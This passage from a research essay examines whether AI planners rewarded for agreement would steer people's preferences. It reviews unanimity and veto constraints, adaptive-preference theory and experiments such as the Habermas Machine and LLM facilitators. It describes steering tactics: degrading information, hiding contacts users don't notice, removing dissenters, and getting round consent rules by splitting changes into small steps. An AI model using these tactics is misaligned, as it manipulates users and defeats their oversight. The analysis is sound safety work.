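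Counting every reachable self can also block changes that nearly everybody would want. Suppose the editor could send Nora's work to a literary agent, which original Nora and flattered Nora would each judge 30 points better than carrying on as before. Suppose the editor could also, through a long and unpleasant campaign, turn Nora into a recluse who would score carrying on as before at 0 and everything else at −1. Because the recluse is reachable, the smallest gain from sending the work is −1, so the planner does nothing. The recluse's one point of disapproval outweighs the other two selves' combined 60 points of approval, even though the recluse will never exist.

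If maximin uses raw scores instead of gains, one extreme self can dictate the choice. Suppose another reachable Nora is in such despair that she scores honest comments at −1,000 and flattery at −999. Her score is the lowest under both options, so maximin selects flattery because she scores it one point higher, whatever the other selves prefer.

The planner could ignore the recluse by counting only the selves who would exist under the policy it is considering or under inaction. But it could then also avoid objections by preventing the selves who would object from ever existing. For example, if learning something about the contract would make Nora regret signing with the agent, the editor could meet the requirement by making sure she never learned it.

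## Unanimity as a constraint instead of a goal

Every planner so far has tried to maximise something, such as agreement, total satisfaction or the smallest gain. Another approach leaves the planner's goal unchanged but forbids the planner from acting against what people want. This seems safer, because the planner isn't rewarded for ending disagreement.

How safe a unanimity constraint is depends on which choices it covers. Suppose the planner earns 1 for each period in which it runs campaign x, but may run x only while both Ann and Ben rank it first. It earns nothing until Ben comes to rank x first, then 1 per period. Picking z first changes Ben's mind and is again worth 9 at γ = 0.9, because the rewards are the same as under the agreement reward. The planner has a reason to change Ben's mind because it needs his consent, so the rule protects him only if it also covers z.

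### What each axiom blocks

Parkes and Procaccia's axioms do cover every pick. Ann ranks x, y, z and Ben ranks y, x, z. The planner can bring Ben round to Ann's ranking either by picking z or, more slowly, by campaigning for x. Three of the axioms have these effects:

| Axiom | May the planner pick z while they disagree? | May it keep campaigning for x? | What must it pick once Ben agrees with Ann? |
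|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | yes | yes | x |
| Condorcet consistency | yes | yes | x |
| Pareto optimality | no | yes | x |

So Parkes and Procaccia's Pareto constraint blocks the worst case but not gradual persuasion. Once Ben agrees, all three axioms require the planner to keep picking x, no matter how it persuaded him.

Pareto optimality also gets weaker as a group grows, because a single supporter can make an option permissible. If Cleo joins and ranks z, x, y, Pareto optimality allows z. But x now beats each rival by two votes to one, so Condorcet consistency forbids z. Before she joined, Pareto optimality forbade z and Condorcet consistency allowed it. If each member of a group of a thousand has an independent 1 percent chance of ranking z above x, the chance that nobody does, and that x therefore rules out z, is about 0.00004. In an organisation with millions of members, Pareto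 optimality would hardly ever forbid anything. Adding Condorcet consistency helps, except in profiles where the majority preferences form a cycle.

### When everyone dislikes the better option

Kulkarni and Neth object to the Pareto constraint for the opposite reason, that it can forbid too much. Their own Pareto condition applies only to the immediate reward, so the planner can pick an option that everyone dislikes now if it probably leads to a better future.

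Suppose the residents of a building can spend this year's budget on repainting the hall or repairing the roof. Repainting is worth 3 to each of them in any year. The repair is worth 1 in the year it happens, but makes every later year worth 5. At γ = 0.9, repainting every year is worth 30 to each resident, and repairing the roof now is worth 46. If the profile records only how much people enjoy each year's work, every resident ranks repainting first every year, so the Pareto constraint always rules out the repair.

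Defenders of the constraint can reply that this profile leaves out what the residents care about. If the residents ranked the options together with their consequences, they would all put the repair first, and Pareto optimality would then require it. Including the consequences doesn't justify z, however. Ann and Ben again get 1 from their first choice, 0.5 from their second and 0 from their third. By their starting preferences, z followed by x forever is worth 9 to Ann and 4.5 to Ben, while x forever is worth 10 and 5, so both would reject z even if they knew everything that would follow.

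I think this reply succeeds against the roof example, but it changes the model. How people rank today's pick now depends on what the planner will do later, so the planner has to announce its policy and keep to it. The reply also makes present preferences decisive. If everyone in a group would come to love something they now expect to hate, the constraint would forbid it, and Kulkarni and Neth could fairly say that this is the case they had in mind.

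### Agreeing to every step

Perhaps people needn't approve the whole plan in advance, as long as they approve each step when it comes. Mara rents one of three flats, A, B or C, and her tastes depend on which one she is used to:

| Flat she is used to | Her ranking |
|---|---|
| A | B, A, C |
| B | C, B, A |
| C | A, C, B |

She starts in A but prefers B, so a letting agent moves her there for a fee of €200. Once she is used to B she wants C, and once she is used to C she wants A. The agent never deceives her, and each time the flat she prefers is worth more to her than the fee. After three moves she is back in A with her original tastes and €600 poorer. She would have approved each move both before and after it. For example, she ranks B above A whether she is used to A or to B.

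These rankings come from the economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker's *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013), but the flats and the fee do not. Apart from the labels, they also match the rankings in Bykvist's example of three possible lives. Von Weizsäcker wants to know how economists can judge whether people are better off when the preferences they judge by change along with people's situations. He proposes an answer based on *improvement sequences*, in which the person prefers each new situation to the one before it, judging by the preferences that the earlier situation gave them. Mara's moves form an improvement sequence that returns to its start, which a theory of progress can't allow.

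Von Weizsäcker's remedy is the hypothesis that preferences are *adaptive*, meaning that whenever someone used to x prefers y to x, they would still prefer y to x once they were used to y. For example, someone who lives in Berlin but would rather live in Paris would still prefer Paris after moving there. Fixed preferences are a special case. The definition also allows someone to prefer x when used to x and y when used to y. It excludes people who always want what they don't have, like Bykvist's person who would regret marrying and regret staying single. Von Weizsäcker (2005) calls such preferences "anti-adaptive" in *The Welfare Economics of Adaptive Preferences*.

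Adaptive preferences rule out a circle of two steps immediately. If Mara moved from x to y because she preferred y, she still prefers y afterwards and won't agree to go back. They don't rule out a circle of three, since her own preferences are adaptive. The 2013 paper therefore needs further conditions for its two theorems, which concern people choosing baskets of goods:

- *Theorem 1*: if preferences are adaptive, no improvement sequence returns to its starting point. This requires that small changes in goods or tastes don't reverse a clear preference, and that more of every good is better. It also requires regularity: if two sets of tastes differ, the curves that join equally good baskets under each may cross only once. With more than two goods, it must also be possible to replace any intermediate step with one that lies between its neighbours.
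- *Theorem 2*: if no improvement sequence returns to its starting point, there is a fixed function V such that V(y) is greater than V(x) exactly when some improvement sequence leads from x to y. Preferences are then adaptive. This requires the same conditions on small changes and on more being better. It also requires that, at given prices and with a given budget, people end up buying the same basket whatever tastes they started with.

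Mara escapes Theorem 1 because she has only three flats to choose from, with nothing in between.

The full proof of Theorem 1 is long, but von Weizsäcker gives a short one for a special case. Write U(x; y) for the value of x to someone used to y, and assume that people value any situation most when they are used to it. Along an improvement sequence x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on:

U(x₀; x₀) < U(x₁; x₀) ≤ U(x₁; x₁) < U(x₂; x₁) ≤ U(x₂; x₂) < …

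Each "<" holds because the person prefers the next step, and each "≤" holds because they then get used to it. The value keeps rising, so the sequence can't return to x₀. This short proof compares the satisfaction of different selves, a comparison the full theorem doesn't need.

A sequence that never returns to its start can still end somewhere bad. Suppose Sam uses an app for 30 minutes a day. He always most prefers 10 minutes more than he is used to, and he ranks other amounts by how close they are to that ideal. His ideal is now 40 minutes, so he would much rather stay at 30 than jump to 180. But he will agree to 40, then to 50, and after fifteen such steps he is at 180. His preferences are adaptive, he approves of each step both before and after it, and he never returns to an earlier amount. The function V ranks 180 minutes above 30.

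For von Weizsäcker, if a person can reach a situation through small improvements, that is a reason to consider it better, even if the person would refuse to go there directly. But a planner who chooses the steps can use them to steer the person. Aneri's planner got her into the police this way, through a job as a parking warden.

Vanberg's *Adaptive Preferences, Normative Individualism, and Individual Liberty* makes two objections that apply to Sam. One is to the theory's *Improvement Axiom*, which holds that people would choose an improvement sequence over staying where they are if they expect such sequences never to lead back to the start. Vanberg finds this plausible for learning the piano but not for using alcohol or tobacco, which is also habit-forming. If Sam could see all fifteen steps at the outset, he would decline them.

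The other objection is that V might justify coercion. If 180 minutes is truly better for Sam than 30, a planner could force him to make the jump, as some parents force a child to practise the piano. Vanberg suggests that a theory in which people's freedom to choose has value doesn't need a single correct ranking, whether or not preferences are adaptive. Von Weizsäcker says the aim is a theory of free choice, so forcing Sam would conflict with it. But then a planner can't use V to decide which of Sam's free choices to encourage.

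### Approval before and after

Mara's and Sam's cases suggest that people should judge the whole change as well as its steps, which leaves the question of when they should judge it. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2008 that a nudge (a way of influencing choices without forbidding any) should make people better off "as judged by themselves".

Paul and Sunstein (2025), in *As Judged by Themselves*, acknowledge that the test gives no unique answer for life-changing choices, because people might be happy with their choice either way. Flattery would change Nora into someone who is afterwards satisfied with it, and honest comments would leave her as she is and satisfied with those, so the test approves whichever the editor chooses. Paul and Sunstein suggest that measures of welfare might break the tie, but recognise serious doubts about whether the two lives are comparable.

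Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes the problem as getting wrong answers rather than getting none. Requiring people to approve of an intervention both before and after it changes them rules out flattering Nora, because she originally prefers honest comments. It also rules out showing Bob conspiracy theories. The earlier self's veto doesn't protect Derek, a would-be poet who approves beforehand of a life he will hate, but his later self's veto does.

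One drawback of requiring both approvals, as Ben's case showed, is that he might reject arguments before hearing them. A planner can also get around the requirement by dividing one large change into many small ones and asking for approval before and after each. Sam would approve all thirty steps. To prevent this, someone has to keep a record of Sam's original preferences and ask the original Sam about the total change, but that version of him no longer exists.

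### A veto for every reachable self

Carroll and colleagues extend the veto from two selves to all of them. Write EU(π; θ) for the total reward that self θ would expect from policy π if that self judged every period. A policy has *unambiguous desirability* if

EU(π; θ) ≥ EU(inaction; θ) for every reachable self θ

The condition requires that no reachable self has a negative gain over inaction. It allows influence unless some reachable self considers that influence worse than inaction.

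Inaction itself always passes, so the condition alone doesn't require the planner to do anything useful. Carroll and colleagues' *ParetoUD* objective adds that the policy must be *Pareto efficient* among those that pass. No other passing policy may be at least as good for every self and better for at least one. Suppose Nora's editor can choose from these policies:

| Policy | Original Nora's gain | Flattered Nora's gain |
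|---|---|---|
| flattery | −26 | 80 |
| honest comments only (inaction) | 0 | 0 |
| spelling drills | 2 | 1 |
| a reading list | 5 | 2 |
| a workshop | 3 | 6 |

Flattery fails because original Nora loses. Inaction and the drills pass, but both Noras prefer the reading list to either. That leaves the reading list and the workshop, and ParetoUD doesn't choose between them. The editor needs a further rule, such as the product of the gains, which favours the workshop by 18 to 10.

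In many important cases, there is no such choice, because only inaction passes. Each period of exposure to conspiracy theories leaves original Bob 110 worse off than inaction would, and believing Bob 200 better off. A policy that exposes Bob for k periods therefore leaves original Bob 110k worse off, so the only acceptable k is 0. Changing when the exposure happens doesn't help, since the two Bobs disagree about every period in the same way. Each additional self also has a veto. If ten selves each had an even chance of disliking a policy, independently of one another, it would pass about once in a thousand times.

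*Constructive Alignment* criticises ParetoUD for this conservatism and attributes it to the fact that inaction always passes. That explanation is doubtful, because ParetoUD replaces inaction with any policy that some self likes more and none likes less. The conservatism comes from disagreement between selves. Carroll and colleagues admit that this conservatism is ParetoUD's main drawback, but add that if a system can do nothing unambiguously good, its designers should perhaps ask whether to build it.

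The guarantee also applies only to expected totals. A policy that gives original Nora an even chance of gaining 20 or losing 10 can pass because her expected gain is 5, even though she ends up worse off half the time.

### Better than what?

How much the condition permits depends on what counts as inaction. Ann and Ben have the same utilities as before, Ann never changes her mind, and the planner can win Ben over either with z or by campaigning for x. There are three reachable selves. At γ = 0.9, they judge the planner's options as follows:

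| Policy | Ann | Original Ben | Converted Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| no campaigns | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| equal turns for x and y | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| x forever | 10 | 5 | 10 |
| z once, then x forever | 9 | 4.5 | 9 |

If inaction means running no campaigns, the baseline is so poor that nearly anything counts as an improvement. Every policy in the table passes, even the one that starts with z. Pareto efficiency then rules out that policy, because all three selves prefer x forever. But x forever remains acceptable, even though it wears Ben down.

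Suppose instead that Ann and Ben would take turns if the planner didn't exist. Original Ben now vetoes always picking x, because that would give him 5 instead of 7.5. With this baseline, the planner can only share the turns equally. No pick gives Ann and original Ben more than 1.5 between them in a period, so their totals can't add up to more than 15, and each can veto anything that gives them less than 7.5.

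Carroll and colleagues want policies that are better than having no system, but their inaction policy describes a system that exists and does nothing. These two baselines can differ once a system is running. If Nora has relied on her editor for years and the editor stops replying, she doesn't return to the life she would have had without one. Carroll and colleagues recommend extra caution about influence where the baseline is especially hard to define.

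*Constructive Alignment* would let the baseline vary with the setting. For an AI tutor, the right comparison may be a human tutor rather than no tutor. The paper also warns against treating non-intervention as neutral when people are already on a harmful path, such as addiction. Both points seem right to me, but they mean someone has to judge what ought to happen without the planner. If the planner's owner makes that judgement, the owner can choose a bad baseline and take credit for improving on it.

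### Preferences about preferences

Even with a good baseline, the selves in these tables score only what the planner picks, not how it changes them. Original Ben gives x forever a 5 whether the planner persuades him through honest debate or pesters him until he gives in. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation of their model and suggest letting each self's reward also depend on changes from one self to another. Economists and philosophers call a preference about one's own preferences a *meta-preference*.

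With no campaigns as the baseline, Ben's score for being pestered is 5. Pestering converts him with probability 0.5 in each period. If he would subtract 6 from his total at the moment he is converted, the expected subtraction, discounted for the delay, is 6 × 0.5/(1 − 0.9 × 0.5), or about 5.45. His score for being pestered falls to about −0.45, and he vetoes it. If he doesn't object to being persuaded in honest debates, their score stays at 5 and they remain acceptable, so the planner can still change his mind, but only in a way he accepts.

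This gives people more control than a ban on influence would, but meta-preferences can change too. A planner might first get Ben used to pestering. Under unambiguous desirability, the original Ben would keep his veto, but a planner that asked only the present Ben would soon get his permission. Von Weizsäcker objects that theories of this kind assume fixed meta-preferences, and so bring back the assumption of fixed preferences they were meant to replace.

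*Constructive Alignment* uses "meta-preferences" differently, to mean limits that designers place on a system. The system tries to increase a person's well-being, which it can only estimate, and may use only policies that stay within five limits. The paper's model divides preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and identity to lasting values, and tracks beliefs separately.

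| Limit | What it asks of the system |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | keep conflict between the layers small |
| Reflective endorsement | leave the person, at the end, with little wish that things had gone differently |
| Bounded influence | keep preferences near those under a baseline policy |
| Epistemic integrity | don't make the beliefs behind people's preferences less accurate |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | keep people's options open when it is unclear what they want |

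Rules that used only scores couldn't distinguish Nora's flattery from Tomas's violin lessons, because the scores were the same. Epistemic integrity also depends on beliefs, so it can forbid the flattery, which gives Nora false beliefs about her writing, and allow the lessons, which needn't give Tomas any false beliefs. It can likewise distinguish Bob's conspiracy theories from Diana's exercise. It helps less with Sam, who may know exactly how long he spends on the app.

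Reflective endorsement relies on the final self, whom the planner can shape, so bounded influence has to provide much of the protection against steering. In every period, this constraint compares the average preferences expected under the system's policy with those expected under the baseline. The gap in any period must not exceed one limit, and the sum of the gaps over all periods must not exceed another.

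If a system tosses a coin to turn a political moderate into an extremist of one side or the other, the formula gives an influence of zero, because the person's expected position on a scale from −1 to 1 is still 0. The limit on each period's gap restricts how far the system can move someone from the baseline, although the paper presents it as a limit on the speed of change. With a limit of 50 minutes and a baseline of 30, the app could move Sam to 80 minutes overnight but could not move him to 90 over ten years.

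The limit on the sum penalizes lasting changes heavily. A tutor who gives a pupil an interest that shifts the pupil's preferences by 1 for a hundred periods uses up 100 of the allowance, while an advertiser who causes a five-period craze ten times as large uses 50. A designer could repair these faults by comparing whole distributions of preferences and measuring how much they change from one period to the next.

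The paper doesn't settle how to divide preferences into layers, how to measure conflict, dissatisfaction, distance or factual error, how strict the limits should be, or which baseline to use. It calls these open research questions that involve value judgements as well as facts. For example, the limit on average influence means little until someone decides how far a tutor may change a child.

The framework also does not guarantee that some policy will stay within all the limits. Inaction always satisfies unambiguous desirability, but it can breach these limits. If a person's beliefs would become less accurate without help, a system that does nothing violates epistemic integrity, but correcting those beliefs might change the person's preferences by more than bounded influence allows. The system would then have to break one limit or the other, and the paper does not rank them.

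## Evidence that preferences move and that planners can move them

Any limit on a planner's influence requires comparing people's preferences with what they would have been without the planner. That comparison is hard to make if people's answers to the same question vary even without a planner. Expecting a planner to steer people also means assuming that it can change their preferences and will plan ahead to do so. Researchers have tested these assumptions separately, some with people and some only in simulations.

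### How steady people's answers are

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney. The descriptions covered eight features, including years on the waiting list, dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants could complete up to five sessions over about two weeks and judged 60 pairs in each. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and features reordered so that people wouldn't recognize the repeats.

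The results cover the 404 people who passed the attention checks and finished at least three sessions. On average, they departed from their usual answer 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the pair. The highest possible rate is 50 percent, because a person's usual answer is the one they give at least half the time. People were less consistent when they found a pair difficult, when they took more features into account and, to a lesser extent, when they took longer to answer.

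Some of this inconsistency may be real change. Keswani and colleagues fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session, and agreement between the models was slightly lower when the sessions were further apart (a correlation of −0.12). But some of the inconsistency arose within a single session, when people's values are unlikely to have changed. Some participants also relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. They may have worked out what they thought or been tired, and we can't tell which from their choices alone.

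The inconsistency also made people harder to predict. The researchers trained a separate neural network on each person's answers, and the networks' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable participants than for the most stable. In three of four tests, errors for the least stable group also grew with the number of questions since training.

The participants were laypeople making hypothetical choices over a matter of days, and only a third of those who passed the attention checks completed three sessions. Nobody was trying to influence the participants, so the study is evidence about how answers vary without a planner.

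Even random variation in people's answers affects a reward for agreement. Suppose everyone in a group prefers x, but each person independently gives another answer 10 percent of the time. A group of five will look unanimous 59 percent of the time, and a group of a hundred almost never will. A planner rewarded for measured unanimity could therefore gain by asking easier questions, which would reduce the random variation without changing what anybody wants.

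### Better wording and changed minds

The Habermas Machine is an AI system that helps groups find common ground. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) studied it in experiments with 5,734 people in the UK, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

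Participants, usually in groups of five, privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose which drafts the group sees. The members rank these, criticise the winner in writing, and then rank a set of revised statements. The researchers trained the system on people's approval, as expressed in earlier participants' ratings and rankings.

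One experiment with 75 groups compared the system's statements with those of a human mediator, who earned a bonus for each statement the group preferred. Participants preferred the system's statement 56 percent of the time. This doesn't mean that anyone changed their mind, because people can endorse a statement that fairly describes their disagreement.

To measure changes of mind, the researchers asked people before and after the discussions whether they agreed with a position such as "Taxes are too high". The position was worded the same way both times, so better wording can't explain a rise in agreement. The researchers defined group agreement as the difference between the percentages on each side, so an 80–20 split scores 60. In three sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, agreement rose by 8.6, 9.3 and 5.9 points. In the first set, the share of groups with everyone on the same side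 rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent.

Participants' own reports suggest that some moved toward the group and that some preferred the group's wording without thinking they had changed their minds. In 60.3 percent of rounds, participants said their view had not changed, and in another 30.1 percent, they said they had moved closer to the group. In 66.6 percent of all rounds, they said the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original text did. So in at least 26.9 percent of rounds, participants must have said both that their view had not changed and that the group statement expressed it better.

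Just reading other people's opinions did not have the same effect. In a comparison experiment, 372 people rated one another's opinions instead of group statements, and their agreement did not change. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence when a human mediator's statement won, so mediation in general may be the cause rather than AI.

Opinions moved towards the majority more often than away from it. The initial majority grew in 29 to 32 percent of rounds, and the minority grew in 20 to 26 percent. This happened even though the revised statements gave minority opinions a weight of 0.36, when minorities averaged only 29 percent of the group.

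The researchers also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. The share who wanted fewer people in prison rose from 60 to 75 percent, and the share who wanted easier entry for asylum seekers rose from 39 to 51 percent. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused these shifts.

In Carroll and colleagues' terms, this is evidence of influence but not of an incentive to steer. The Habermas Machine chose statements that it predicted people would endorse. Its training did not reward it for moving their opinions on the underlying question, but the opinions moved anyway. The final survey came immediately after the discussions, so we do not know how long the changes lasted.

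### Criticism and later experiments

Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg criticised the study in a letter to *Science*. According to *Letter in Science (2025)*, a short summary by the research group MINT, they argue that participants may trust the system because they misunderstand its design and think it more objective than it is. If so, some of the convergence could come from deference to the machine rather than good reasons.

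*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection by Volpe to the goal itself. Volpe argues that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's autonomy in discussion, and that Habermas never held that deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection. They noted that a group statement can include a range of opinions and that people may endorse it as a fair record of their disagreement. This is a good defence of the group statements, but it doesn't address the shift in people's positions.

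In a follow-up, *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) describe an earlier version of the system that combined people's predicted satisfaction using rules ranging from utilitarian to Rawlsian. They now favour rankings, partly because it is doubtful that one person's strength of preference can be compared with another's, and partly because people could gain influence by exaggerating theirs. Changing the rule affects whose views count in choosing a statement, but not whether reading it changes anyone's mind.

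Later experiments used different procedures, so they are not replications. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three helped divide $7,200 among nine charities. Each group held three five-minute text discussions. Groups whose members ended up closer to agreement had more say over the real donations, which rewarded the participants themselves for agreeing.

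The larger of the two experiments, with 675 people, compared two kinds of AI facilitator with no facilitator. Neither significantly increased agreement, perhaps because it was already high, with a median score of 91 out of 100 after the first discussion. But the facilitators did change where the money went. The Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with one facilitator and 3.8 less with the other. Transcripts suggest that the facilitators repeated unusual proposals when summarising the discussion and so gave them more weight.

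Parisi and colleagues call this "algorithmic steering", but "side effect" is a better description because nobody had rewarded the facilitators for moving money away from a charity. The analysis was exploratory, and nine charities and two facilitators allowed eighteen comparisons, but the reported result (p < 0.001) would remain significant after a standard correction for that number.

Participants preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive, but it did not make participation more equal. Developers who train facilitators on such preferences would therefore reward them for making a discussion feel better.

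*Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) measured how much opinions converged during group discussion and in which direction they moved. The distance between a group's two most extreme opinions shrank by 0.56 points when members had prepared with AI-guided reflection, and by 0.37 and 0.45 points in the other two conditions. The average direction of opinion change did not differ between conditions, which the paper takes as a sign that the AI did not systematically steer people. But the average would also stay the same if the AI pulled both extremes equally towards the middle.

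People also change their views when they talk to an AI system alone. In a randomised experiment, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx had 4,088 Americans discuss 65 policy proposals with six language models, and found that the models substantially influenced participants' opinions. To judge whether such influence is acceptable, the researchers compared it with opinion changes in four deliberative polls, which survey people before and after organised discussion.

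This standard allows people to learn something. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, a post about the project, warns that rewarding models for leaving users' views unchanged could lead the models to prevent changes that users want. The same problem arose with the robot that kept its partner away from the onions.

### Recovering opinions from before the influence

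A planner that wants to ignore agreement produced by influence has to know what people would have said without that influence. *Bayesian Optimization for Building Social-Influence-Free Consensus* proves that no rule can reliably recover this from influenced answers alone. As a workaround, it models a person's public score for an option as a weighted average of their own private score and other people's.

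In one of the paper's examples, an influencer gives weight 0.9 to their own scores and 0.1 to a follower's. The follower gives 0.6 to the influencer's scores and only 0.4 to their own. With invented private scores, these weights have the following effect:

| | Private score for x | Private score for y | Public score for x | Public score for y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Influencer | 10 | 0 | 9 | 1.2 |
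| Follower | 0 | 12 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Total | 10 | 12 | 15 | 6 |

Option y has the higher private total, but in a public vote both people choose x. Someone who knew the weights could calculate the private scores. The paper's algorithm is not given the weights, so it estimates them by comparing public votes, such as a show of hands, with private ones, such as individual interviews, which take more work to collect. Over time, it needs private votes less often.

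Some influence is irreversible. If both people gave the same weights to the same private scores, their public scores would be identical, and nobody could tell from those public scores who had wanted what, though private votes would still be informative.

The paper tests the algorithm on ten tasks, including planning a trip and building a team. On the tasks drawn from real-world problems, it outperformed simplified versions that ignored differences between people or the link between public and private votes. These tests show how quickly the algorithm can find the uninfluenced choice if the paper's assumptions about influence hold.

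They do not show that private votes would protect people from a planner. A private interview can remove the pressure of voting in front of others, but it can't reverse a real change of mind. Once Ben has adopted Ann's ranking, he will choose x in private too. To learn his original ranking, the planner would have to interview him before trying to persuade him.

### Planners that steer in simulations

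*Steering the Herd* (Arghal, He and colleagues, 2025) studies a planner that controls how accurate people's information is. In the paper's simulations, people decide one after another whether to buy a car that may be good or bad. Each person sees what earlier people chose and receives a private message about the car. The planner can pay to change how likely the message is to be right, but it can't lie and doesn't know whether the car is good.

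An *altruistic* planner wants people to buy the car only if it is good, and pays for clearer messages when public opinion is uncertain and they are not too expensive. A *biased* planner wants people to buy the car whether or not it is good, and sometimes pays to make the messages less clear.

Suppose people think there is a 70 percent chance that the car is good, and messages are normally right 80 percent of the time. A negative message lowers a person's estimate to about 37 percent, so they don't buy. If the planner makes messages right only 69 percent of the time, a negative message lowers the estimate only to 51 percent, and the person buys anyway. Everyone buys regardless of their message, so later customers learn nothing from earlier purchases, and the planner can do the same again.

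Arghal and colleagues calculated the best policies and ran simulations in which language models played the planner and the customers. When the car was bad, the biased planners reduced customers' welfare by 40 to 50 percent compared with no intervention. The language-model planner came within 10 percent of the calculated policy for most levels of public belief. Planners that considered the effect on later customers did much better for themselves than short-sighted ones, as expected from the argument about patience.

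No people took part in these simulations, and the researchers gave the language-model planner its goal in a prompt. The results show that such a planner can find a strategy for steering people, but not that training on approval would give it that goal. The customers want a good car throughout, so the planner changes only what they believe about the car.

There is little evidence about whether systems trained on people's approval learn to steer them. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) links competition for audiences to misalignment in language models, but a model can win over an audience without changing what that audience wants. Opinions did move in the Habermas Machine study, but the system learned from approval of each statement rather than from later agreement.

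Some simulations reward consensus directly. In *H-NeiFi* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a system tries to bring the users of a simulated social network to a preset opinion over many rounds by hiding some of their contacts. For users it classes as experts, it keeps only contacts whose influence would move them closer to that opinion. If the target is 0.5 and an expert is at 0.2, the system hides a contact at 0.1 but keeps one at 0.6, because the midpoint between 0.2 and 0.6 is 0.4, which is closer to the target.

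For everyone else, the system learns which contacts to hide by trial and error, using a reward that counts effects many steps ahead. It reached consensus 22.0 to 30.7 percent faster than the methods it was compared with. Guo and colleagues describe this approach as protecting users' autonomy, partly because people rarely notice when a contact temporarily disappears. That is a weak defence, since people can't object to influence they don't notice.

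*PACIFIER* (2026) rewards a planner at each step for reducing polarization in a simulated network. Depending on the version, the planner can make a user's opinion neutral, make only their expressed opinion neutral, or remove them from the network. The reward depends on how much polarization remains, so a planner can earn it by changing the minds of people who disagree or by removing them.

*Counterfactual Public Opinion Projection for Intervention Decision-Making* (2026) uses a model to recommend measures such as official announcements or account moderation. The model scores four measures by how much they should reduce public attention and polarization, compared with doing nothing. At least one measure scored better than doing nothing in 79.7 percent of 296 past events without a verified intervention. That figure alone is not evidence that intervening works, because at least one of the four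 measures would score better 80 percent of the time if the estimates for all five options differed only by chance.

Simulated people are also an uncertain guide to how real people change their minds. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) also includes a small study in which the simulation understated how much people converged. Twenty people discussed the ethics of using AI in hiring. The gap between those with and without job-hunting experience fell from 2.59 to 0.60 on the study's scale, but two versions of the simulation narrowed it by only about a third as much.

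In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), language models failed to reproduce the opinion changes of a real citizens' panel. The results were similar when the models produced separate monologues instead of talking to each other. A planner that tested persuasion on such models could badly misjudge how it would affect people.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies tests the whole argument with people: a planner rewarded for agreement over many rounds of group decisions, where each decision can change what people want in the next. Several come close:

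| Study | Tested on | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues | people | a reward for later agreement |
| Charity donations, Parisi and colleagues | people | a planner trained for agreement, and the same options in every round |
| Car purchases, Arghal and colleagues | language models and calculations | a reward for agreement, and preferences that change |
| Hidden contacts, Guo and colleagues | simulated opinions | people, and decisions made for the group |

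Each round of the charity experiment used different charities, so changing someone's mind about one charity could not make agreement easier in the next round. The participants also knew that agreement would give them more influence over the donations, so they may have moved their numbers closer together without changing their minds.

*Beyond Moderation* describes a discussion platform where an AI system writes consensus statements, people vote on them, and the system uses their agreement to suggest topics for the next round. This process is close to a sequence of decisions that shape later opinions. The paper reports more nuanced conversations and outcomes that participants preferred, with the strongest effects among people with the most extreme initial views. These results don't show whether a system rewarded for agreement would plan ahead to change people's minds.

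Researchers could adapt the charity experiment to test whether a planner learns to steer people. They would keep the same charities in every round and let an AI planner allocate each round's money. One planner would learn to maximise agreement in the current round, and another to maximise total agreement over ten rounds. A third set of groups would have no planner, to show how opinions change by themselves. If the planner with the longer horizon learned to start with unpopular choices that made people agree later, that would be direct evidence of steering. Researchers should collect people's preferences privately, without rewarding them for agreeing, and ask again some weeks later.
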